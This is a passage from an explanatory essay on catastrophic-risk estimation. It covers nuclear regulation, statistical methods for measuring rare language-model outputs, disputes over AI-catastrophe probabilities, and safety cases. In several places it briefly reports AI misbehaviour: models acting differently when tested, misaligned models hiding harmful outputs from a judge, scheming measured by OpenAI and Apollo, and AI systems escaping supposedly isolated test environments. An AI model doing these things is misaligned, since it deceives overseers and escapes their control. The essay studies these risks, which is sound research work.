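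The programme tests a reactor's safeguards against real events, but its risk models can omit the same causes as the original assessments. It also relies on reporting, and the NRC's September 2026 proposal would change the reporting of defects and non-emergency events and reduce routine paperwork. Whether this weakens the programme depends on which reports disappear. Other industries collect similar data. For example, the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Precursor Safety Data Publications* include reports on well-control equipment at offshore oil and gas sites.

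### Other ways to correct an approval

Part 53 requires operators to update their risk assessments at least every five years, and British nuclear sites carry out a full safety review about every ten years. An update that only adds new failure rates will not reveal a wrong assumption in the model, so reviewers also need to question the model's structure.

Outside experts can question a regulator's assumptions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has an independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which Congress established in 1957. In November 2026 the NRC issued a rule to limit the committee mainly to reviews required by law and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would no longer automatically review licence renewals or assess the NRC's safety research every three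 years. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The committee would have more time for new designs but would lose a routine chance to question assumptions about ageing plants.

A separate NRC rule, finalised in October 2026, lets applicants reuse evidence from reactors that other government departments have tested. Applicants must identify differences in design, site and hazards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. The 787 battery showed why this safeguard is important. The NRC says it will still review each application independently. But FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency has lost many staff, including, in Commissioner Bradley Crowell's words, "the very senior, most experienced folks".

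Licences can also carry conditions that limit exposure to a known weakness. When a faulty signal shut off one emergency cooling system at the Hatch plant in Georgia in December 2023, operators had 14 days under the licence to restore it, and they did so in about four hours.

If a design proves less safe than expected, the regulator can order changes or withdraw approval. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation Airplanes* (2026) imposed stricter limits on every aircraft of two Gulfstream models. This power helps only if the agency acts soon enough. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its life if nobody fixed the fault. The agency told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the fleet only after the second crash, in March 2019.

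### The debate over precaution

Critics of these practices argue that layers of caution hide the best estimate. If an analyst doubles each of five inputs that are multiplied together, the result is 32 times too high, and if a regulator then demands a tenfold margin, the combined factor is 320. This can distort choices between designs, because the one with the less cautious analysis looks safer. Analysts can avoid the problem by publishing the best estimate, its uncertainty and the added margin separately.

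A safety margin that looks excessive may later prove necessary. Tohoku Electric expected tsunamis of about 3 metres when it planned the Onagawa nuclear plant in Japan, but built the plant 14.8 metres above sea level. The 2011 tsunami reached about 13 metres there, and the reactors shut down safely. Before 2011, a review of unnecessary costs could easily have singled out that extra height. One success does not justify every margin, however, because nobody keeps a similar record of margins that were never needed.

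The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more broadly in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle, which calls for regulation whenever serious harm is possible, gives no guidance because regulation can also cause harm. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its reactors and electricity prices rose as utilities burned more imported fuel. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated that the higher prices led people to heat their homes less, causing at least 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident. The statistical estimate of deaths from cold could be wrong, but it is based on a harm common enough to measure, unlike any estimate of the chance of another meltdown.

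Sunstein's objection applies more strongly to shutting down an industry than to requiring a second safeguard on a plant that will run anyway. He also accepts a narrower principle for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators consider the costs and risks of precautions. The British rule similarly requires more than an ordinary cost-benefit test would, but not unlimited spending. Even so, many small requirements can together make reactors too expensive to build, and a nuclear regulator's safety limits generally don't account for deaths from the coal or gas plants that run instead.

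Regulators also need numbers to set priorities. The NRC screens event reports by qualitative criteria, but it ranks the remaining events by the calculated chance of core damage. An estimate can be useful for this purpose even if it is far too low. If two improvements cost the same, but one cuts the calculated risk by ten in a million per year and the other by one in a million, the first still reduces risk ten times as much when every figure is ten times too low. The comparison fails if the model leaves out a danger that only one of the improvements would prevent. For example, a higher sea wall would rank near the bottom in a model that left out large tsunamis, even if analysts had estimated every other risk carefully.

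## Measurements of rare behaviour in AI systems

How often a given language model produces a given kind of output is the one part of AI risk where researchers can measure very small probabilities. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually chooses each token partly at random, so this rate is an ordinary frequency. A developer can run the model a billion times to measure it, whereas nobody can run a reactor that many times to see how often it melts down.

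Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that models in use answer billions of queries a day, while a typical test contains hundreds or thousands. At a billion queries a day, an output with a probability of one in 10 million per query appears about 100 times a day. A developer who tried a million queries before release would have a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. Estimating the rate to within about 10 percent would take roughly 100 occurrences, which would require about a billion queries, and a person or program would have to check every response.

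Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the problem its current form. The task is to estimate the probability that a random input from a specified distribution leads to an output with a specified property, when that probability is too small to measure by direct sampling. Sampling would give a count of zero whether the probability was one in 10 billion or one in 100 billion billion, so it cannot distinguish between them.

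Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a model would rank one particular token as the most likely next token. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and random inputs generated from eight recipes, such as strings of English words. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs per recipe to establish the true probabilities, and chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few to expect even one hit from random sampling on the most common target. The best methods were forms of importance sampling.

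### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from an altered distribution in which the event is common, then weights each result to undo the alteration. The weight is the result's probability under the original distribution, p(x), divided by its probability under the altered one, q(x). With n samples, the estimate is:

(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all samples that have the property

As an invented example, suppose that two responses, A and B, count as failures.

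| Response | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 in 10 million | 20% | 4 in a million |
| B | 2 in 10 million | 20% | 1 in a million |
| Anything else | nearly always | 60% | counts as zero |

A thousand samples from the altered model would contain about 200 of each failure. Their weights, in millionths, add up to 200 × 4 + 200 × 1 = 1,000. Dividing by the 1,000 samples gives one in a million, the true rate. The standard error is about 5 percent of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 400 million responses for the same precision.

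Now suppose both models also produce a third failure, C, once in 100,000 responses. The true rate is then 11 in a million, but a thousand samples have a 99 percent chance of containing no C. Without C, the estimate stays near one in a million, with the same small margin of error. The method is still correct on average, because the occasional run that includes C gives an estimate of about one in 1,000. But a researcher who runs it once will probably get about one-eleventh of the true rate.

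Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole responses. For each fixed request, they estimated how often random sampling from the model would produce a response that a second model judged harmful. They tested five openly available models on 313 requests, drawing samples from altered versions of the models that gave harmful responses more often. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and that the method generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

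The evidence for the claim is weak at a probability of one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 direct samples per request. An event of that probability would occur once on average in 10,000 samples, and 37 percent of the time it would not occur at all. They left out requests for which the behaviour never occurred in the direct samples, which removes many of the cases where direct sampling gave too low a figure. A single occurrence in 10,000 samples is consistent with any probability from about 2.5 to 560 in a million. The comparison is much more informative for probabilities of one in 1,000 or higher.

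Some of their estimates are far lower, such as five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4. When they had another model reword that request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards, the highest estimate was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be somewhat inflated, and nobody could check the lower figure by direct sampling. But the estimates for many other requests also shifted greatly with rewording, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how the model will respond to another.

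*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varies the inputs instead. Its method uses a few trial runs to find the kinds of question a model often gets wrong, then samples mostly from those. For models that fail once in every 1,000 to 10,000 questions, the reported standard error is about 1 percent of the estimate. Direct sampling would need 10 million to 100 million questions to match that. However, the "five nines" in the title means 99.999 percent reliability, or one failure in 100,000, which is ten times rarer than the lowest failure rate in that range.

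In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied a very small model that writes children's stories. One of their rare events was a story too difficult for children to read. They combined samples from several altered distributions, each pushed further towards the rare outcome. Using about as much generated text as 4.2 million direct samples, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could detect. For the rarest outcomes, however, some estimates changed by almost their full value when the researchers doubled the length of the sampling runs, so they consider those estimates likely to be right only to the nearest order of magnitude.

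The paper's analysis required about a billion tokens. The paper cites a figure of about 10^15 tokens a month for Google's Gemini models, or a billion tokens every 2.6 seconds. A large developer could therefore run a similar analysis on many prompts.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones and multiplies their conditional probabilities. It needs a score that rises as a response gets closer to the event. If s is the score, T the target and L₁ and L₂ two lower levels, then:

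P(s ≥ T) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ T | s ≥ L₂)

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method on ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they could only query from outside. They looked for extremely long or repetitive responses, which waste computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the event was a response of at least 20,000 tokens.

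They started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 that led to the longest responses. They then made small random changes to those prompts, rejecting any change that made the response shorter than the current minimum length, until they had 1,000 again. A further rule for accepting changes kept the new set representative of all prompts whose responses met that minimum. They repeated this until enough responses reached the target length.

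| Minimum length of response, in tokens | Share of the current set | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| 878 | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 1,719 | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 8,118 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 33.5% | 3.35 in 10,000 |

This took 3,700 queries. Direct sampling with the same number of queries would have found about one such response. Each share is conditional on the level before it, so multiplying the shares does not assume independence.

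Length suits this method because it increases gradually. An output that is either present or absent has no intermediate levels, and Dorman and colleagues note that researchers must then construct a smoothly varying substitute score. If the substitute is poor, the first step may discard the prompts that would have led to the event.

Eshra and colleagues also found that their estimates depend heavily on the assumed distribution of prompts. They assembled each prompt at random from the vocabulary of a second model, and changing that second model changed the estimate by a factor of up to about 59. The estimated chance that Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B would give an over-long response was 54.5 percent under one distribution and 0.93 percent under another. The choice of distribution also affected comparisons between models. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning was 1.2 times as likely as Qwen3.8-27B to give a highly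 repetitive response under one distribution, and seven times as likely under another.

Both figures for a model can be correct, because each describes a different set of prompts. Eshra and colleagues say that none of their figures estimates how often the behaviour occurs in actual use.

### Extrapolation from a small test

Jones and colleagues use a test of a few hundred queries to forecast what will happen in tens of thousands. For each test query, they estimate the probability that it produces the output in question, which can be above zero even if the model has never produced that output in testing. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that, for large n, it often approximately follows:

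−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

The constants c and k come from a line fitted to the ten highest values in the test. As a simplified example with two values, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a probability above one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). When n rises from 100 to 1,000, the exponent goes from −6 to −4, so its size shrinks by a third each time n increases tenfold.

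| Number of queries | Power of ten | Highest probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The forecast is sensitive to the highest values in the test. If the second value had been one in 30,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about one in 310, five times lower.

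Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic developed them. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of a particular piece of text instead of judging whole responses.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by an average factor of at least about 3,000 (3.5 orders of magnitude). The method underestimated the true value in 34 percent of cases. A simpler method, which converted all the test results to a suitable scale and fitted a bell curve to them, did so in 72 percent.

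### Scoring the estimates

Researchers need a scoring rule to compare these methods, and squared error, as in the Brier score, hardly registers mistakes about very small probabilities. Wu and Hilton used a rule based on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

Lower scores are better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero would score infinity. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

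In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) designed a scoring rule that avoids this adjustment. It gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty, and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Like the Brier score, it rewards honest estimates on average.

They used the new rule to compare methods on Wu and Hilton's small models. Their own version of multilevel splitting works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally, instead of on text. The main alternative, from Wu and Hilton, splits each set of activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 runs give more than four billion artificial cases. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, splitting did better on two of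 the three models and about as well on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more, the pairing method did better because it tends to overestimate.

A safety regulator may therefore prefer the less accurate method. But an estimator that is usually too high does not provide an upper bound, because any single estimate may still be too low. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates are not certified bounds either, partly because some of the activations they sample may not correspond to any text a user could enter.

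The next table shows how four of the studies from 2026 checked their results.

| Study | Models | Event | Comparison with direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Five open models | Judge classes a response as harmful | 10,000 samples per request; general agreement, but little information below 1 in 10,000 |
| Dorman and colleagues | One story-writing model with 8 million parameters | Very hard or very easy text; very likely or unlikely text | 4.2 million samples; smaller relative errors in the tail |
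| Parulekar and Liu | Three models with one to four layers | One token becomes the top choice | 4.3 billion samples; at 1 in a billion, the reference value has a standard error of about 48% |
| Eshra and colleagues | Ten open and two commercial models | Over-long or repetitive response | Four combinations of model and prompts; average estimates fell within the 95% intervals |

The lowest probability estimates that have been checked directly come from the smallest models and the simplest event. Eshra and colleagues tested much larger models, but their lowest estimate was 2.3 in 10,000, and they claim accuracy only over the range their comparisons cover.

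### From an output to a catastrophe

Even an accurate output rate applies only to the mix of prompts the researchers assumed. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10 million ordinary queries and to one in 1,000 queries of an unusual kind. If the unusual kind grows from almost nothing to 1 percent of all queries, the overall rate rises about a hundredfold, although the model has not changed. A new product, a different group of users or a popular new way of phrasing requests could cause such a shift.

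People who want to misuse a model also choose their queries deliberately. They can learn from failed attempts and share what works, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Jones and colleagues assume that adversaries do not adapt and that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in use. Their forecasts account for a larger number of queries but not for adversaries improving their queries over time.

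A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Larger samples do not solve this, because they all come from the test. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the chance of catastrophic behaviour over a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input that the model could receive in use. This would require a method that works even if nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour.

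Wu and Hilton compare the problem to a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input for a chosen output is practically impossible. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the function as random. Importance sampling would fail here because it has to find inputs that produce the output. They therefore remain interested in methods based on activations, even though these did worse in their experiments. No such method has yet passed a comparable test on a large model that conceals its behaviour.

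The judge that classifies the outputs can also be wrong. If it wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, a true rate of one in a million will look about a hundred times higher. If it misses most dangerous responses because they look harmless, the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues warn that a misaligned model that is capable enough could produce harmful outputs that escape detection.

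Most of these studies score single responses, whereas a catastrophe might require a long series of actions. If each of 1,000 steps in a task had an independent one-in-10-million chance of a dangerous error, the chance of at least one error would be about one in 10,000. But the steps are unlikely to be independent, since one error can lead to another or prompt the system to correct itself.

A dangerous output causes harm only if a person or another system acts on it and other safeguards fail. A model that produced 100 such outputs a day would produce 36,500 a year. If each had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a catastrophe, the yearly probability would be about one in 27,000. If the chance were one in a million, it would be about 3.6 percent. Sampling the model can establish how many dangerous outputs to expect, but it provides no evidence about how likely each one is to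 lead to a catastrophe.

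## Estimates of AI catastrophe and what the law asks of them

Published estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are mostly people's judgements. Unlike the figures for reactors and colliders, many of these estimates are not small, and they vary widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 0.001 and a "concerned" group put it at 0.25.

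The Forecasting Research Institute ran this study as an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Spread over the 75 years to 2100, the two groups' estimates correspond to yearly chances of about one in 75,000 for the sceptics and one in 260 for the other group. Even the sceptics' figure is about 13 times the Skull Valley limit of one in a million per year, and it concerns a far greater harm.

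The concerned group gave weight to past cases of more intelligent beings driving less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics expected sweeping changes to happen slowly. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

### The dispute over using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a government must be able to justify restricting people's freedom, and that estimates of AI existential risk do not provide that justification. They consider whether past cases, a theory or a forecaster's record could support such an estimate.

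An insurer can predict a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the result by 20 percent. No such record exists for extinction by AI. Forecasters have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these cases is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

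Theory can sometimes make up for the lack of a record of past catastrophes. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and politics, for which nobody has a comparable theory.

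Forecasters must then rely on their own judgement. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The participants explained their reasoning at length, but Narayanan and Kapoor found that they did not use quantitative models, especially for what would happen after someone built a powerful AI.

A good record on other questions might still show whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor test this idea with two imaginary forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives an answer below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, showing reliably that the forecaster without this limit is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

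These figures overstate the difficulty, because the two forecasters answer different questions and only 1 percent of the questions can show a difference between them. If both answered the same questions, all with true chances below 1 percent, about 1,400 questions would be enough to tell them apart under the logarithmic score. But if the second forecaster's minimum were one in a million, the equivalent test would take about 14 million questions. Skill on those questions also might not carry over to AI.

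Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They accept that other biases could make estimates too low, but do not examine those biases, because they think people who want restrictions must justify their numbers.

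Forecasters who defend the estimates reply that people will make claims about the future anyway, and that words are vaguer than numbers. When 23 NATO officers put percentages on phrases like those in intelligence reports, their answers for the same phrase varied widely. Changes in a forecast can also be informative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. However, wars have many more precedents than AI catastrophes.

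Giving numerical estimates can also commit people to changing their minds. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day at 1 percent. If the attack happens, the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe could rise under Bayes' rule by a factor of up to 100, to one in 10,000. Someone who had given the attack an 80 percent chance could raise their estimate of catastrophe by at most a quarter. Stating these numbers in advance shows which precursors each side should treat as important evidence.

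Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should act, but only through policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development and argue that these would probably increase the risk. One reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Another pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk. An asteroid forecast can leave out human efforts to deflect the asteroid, but there is no obvious way to leave safety work out of an AI risk forecast, because companies need to make their systems controllable to sell them.

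Price draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the uncertainty, arguing that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A hospital emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would be far worse than needlessly investigating one, so Price wants stronger evidence from those who would set the risk aside.

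He suggests a comparison with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and calls this rate a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. By his own principle, the bound should be much lower. A one-in-10-million chance of a crash that kills 150 people is an expected loss of 0.000015 lives, whereas the same chance of killing eight billion is an expected loss of 800. The comparison also leaves open what counts as one "flight" for AI, such as a single product or a decade of development.

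How much the disagreement matters depends on what a precaution costs. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and that a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk. The precaution is worth $10 billion at the sceptics' estimate of 0.001 and $2.5 trillion at the concerned group's 0.25. Both groups should accept it if it costs less than $10 billion and reject it if it costs more than $2.5 trillion. Their 250-fold disagreement affects the decision only if the cost is between those amounts, though the cost of halting AI development could easily be in that range.

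The dispute is also about who bears the burden of proof, which decided some of the court cases described earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor would place it on a government that wants to restrict AI, much as the US Supreme Court required the workplace safety agency to show that benzene posed a significant risk. Price would place it on those who want to dismiss the danger. Where the burden falls determines which side loses when the estimates are poor.

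### Belief and plausibility

Lohn thinks some of the disagreement exists because a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. He proposes reporting two other numbers with it. "Belief" measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and "plausibility" measures what remains possible after subtracting the evidence against it. Both terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical method for combining incomplete evidence.

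He illustrates them with a six-sided die. A player has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three.

| Measure | Reasoning | Value for rolling a star |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | One of the six sides certainly has a star | 1/6 |
| Probability | One of the three visible sides has a star | 1/3 |
| Plausibility | Four of the six sides could have a star | 4/6 |

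If the player saw all six sides, the three values would be equal. The gap between belief and plausibility therefore shows how much the player does not know.

For an AI catastrophe, Lohn would have each expert divide a total of one into C, the certainty that it will happen, N, the certainty that it will not, and I, ignorance. Then:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

The sceptics and the concerned group could in principle agree completely on the evidence for catastrophe. The values below are Lohn's illustration, because nobody asked the participants for theirs.

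| Group | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

With these values, the groups disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they do not know. More evidence that AI is safe could then narrow the disagreement, but further debate about how a catastrophe might happen would achieve little.

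The method can also distinguish two claims of one in a million. An analyst with complete evidence might set C at 0.000001 and N at 0.999999, which gives a plausibility of one in a million. Another might set C at one in a billion, N at about 0.001 and I at 0.999, which still gives a probability of one in a million but a plausibility of 99.9 percent. A regulator should trust the second claim much less.

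The results depend heavily on how an analyst interprets and combines the answers. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent confident of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85 and 80 percent represent ignorance, the combined belief is 0.32 and the combined plausibility is 1. If they represent confidence that no catastrophe will occur, a standard formula called Dempster's rule gives 0.042 for both. Yager's rule, an alternative, treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32.

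Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming. Some of the rules can also produce paradoxical results, and experts have had less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability. He argues that the main benefit is clearer communication rather than greater accuracy. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe.

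These questions are useful and take little effort to ask. The plausibility figure is easier to misuse. A danger that someone has just invented and nobody has studied has a belief of zero and a plausibility of one. A large plausibility value may only mean that nobody has looked for evidence against the danger, so it is a better reason to fund research than to ban an activity. Lohn nevertheless expects that large values may motivate more aggressive policy.

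### Models of AI risk

Researchers have also tried to calculate AI risk by splitting it into steps, as engineers do for reactors. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 22 experts and compare two leading methods. The co-authors include Lohn and developers of both methods, so their criticisms of the methods are more persuasive than their view that the field needs such models.

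One method, by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, starts with a particular scenario, such as a ransomware attack. Analysts first use historical data to estimate how many attackers there would be without AI, how often they would try, how likely they would be to succeed and how much damage they would do. Experts then use an AI model's scores on standard hacking tests to judge how the model would change these values.

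Suppose, for example, that 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, that 5 percent of the attacks succeed, and that each success costs $2 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If an AI model raises these values to 120 groups, 15 attempts each and a 7 percent success rate, the expected loss rises to $252 million, an increase of $152 million due to the model. In practice, the analysts use ranges instead of single values and run the calculation thousands of times to get a range of losses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that researchers have applied the method to nine cybersecurity risks.

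The other method, by Jackson and colleagues, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The method estimates whether a threat from AI has crossed a limit that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. A network can show how attack and defence affect each other's chances, but it needs many inputs. An event with ten causes, each either present or absent, needs 1,024 probabilities. Standard networks also cannot represent feedback, such as attackers changing their tactics after a defender responds.

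Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. If an AI model has a 50 percent chance of doubling each of three independent inputs, there is a one in eight chance that all three double and the loss rises eightfold. If one underlying skill drives all three, the chance is one in two. Analysts could model these links, but ten inputs have 45 possible pairs, and there is no data on most of them.

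The models also cover only the scenarios that analysts have chosen. Workshop participants concluded that many of the results may therefore be lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can show that a risk is above a legal limit, but not that it is below one. The results are lower bounds only if the analysts have not overestimated the risk from the scenarios they included, and expert judgements can be too high as well as too low.

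*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find more scenarios. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. One team would write detailed accounts of possible AI disasters, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate their probability and cost. The teams would repeat this process to identify more possible disasters over time.

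Their model is a US government programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. One scenario specifies a car bomb at a street corner in Atlanta, the amount of radioactive caesium it contains and the direction of the wind. But insurers in that programme assume the attack happens and estimate only the losses. Underwriters of AI risk would also have to estimate how likely each disaster was, without any record of such disasters. A detailed story can make this judgement worse, because people often find it more convincing than a general description, even though every added detail makes the event less probable.

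Nobody can yet check risk models for AI against a record of catastrophes, as insurers can check flood models against flood records. Even reports of ordinary cyberattacks rarely show whether the attackers used AI. Researchers can test individual steps in a risk model, for example by measuring how much more novice hackers achieve with an AI system than other novices do without one. Risk models can also be useful without an accurate overall estimate if the same precaution ranks highest in several models built on different assumptions. That agreement is weak evidence if all the models omit the same danger.

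Some researchers use language models in place of scarce human experts. Jackson and colleagues consider this promising but warn that using an AI system to estimate the danger from similar systems is circular. A capable model might even have reasons to give misleading answers.

### What safety cases add

Jackson and colleagues recommend using a risk model's results as evidence within a safety case, which must give reasons for accepting the model's estimate. The safety case can then include the assumptions behind the estimate, such as that a safeguard will still work when someone tries to defeat it.

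British nuclear regulators and operators began using safety cases formally in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from this tradition of safety engineering, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have adopted the term but follow too little of the method. A traditional safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use, whereas AI safety cases mostly try to justify releasing a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it passed its final tests. For an AI model, such decisions might include which information about weapons to remove from its training data.

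Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the reasoning. One proposed safety case claims that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, and cites evidence. A proper case would also explain why the evidence supports the claim. If a system fails a set of hacking tests, for instance, the developer has to explain why it would also fail with better tools or more attempts.

Most AI safety cases are qualitative, and the numbers they could use often measure something other than catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues cite an experiment on scheming, which means that a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, reported that a training method cut the rate of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. This is evidence that the training helps, but the rate of scheming in a test is not the probability of a catastrophe.

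Suppose a developer's safety case concludes that a new system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. If the argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is also 1 percent if it is, Ord and colleagues' formula gives:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The overall chance is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the developer's figure. The 1 percent chance of harm if the argument is flawed is a guess. Replacing it with the sceptics' 0.1 percent gives an overall chance of about one in 91,000, and the concerned group's 25 percent gives about one in 400. Both groups were estimating the risk from all AI until 2100 rather than from one flawed safety case, so these results only show how much the overall chance depends on the guess.

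Such an argument might assume that safeguards such as isolating the test system work, but in several incidents in 2026, AI systems in supposedly isolated tests reached outside networks.

Feakins and colleagues note that if the severity of an existential catastrophe is infinite, even a negligible chance of one makes the calculated risk infinite. They suggest the British standard of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, which requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. No cost can be grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so the standard works only if someone puts a finite value on the catastrophe. Posner faced the same difficulty in his calculation for the Brookhaven collider.

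Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit AI at all. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, and they are less useful when the dangers are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case cannot rule out a danger that nobody has identified, and a well-organised document may make people more confident than the evidence justifies. Feakins and colleagues partly share this concern and warn against "paper safety", in which developers use the document only to approve a decision they have already made.

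### What laws and codes require

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must model and estimate the main risks from their models. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define them, and experts disagree about what they are.

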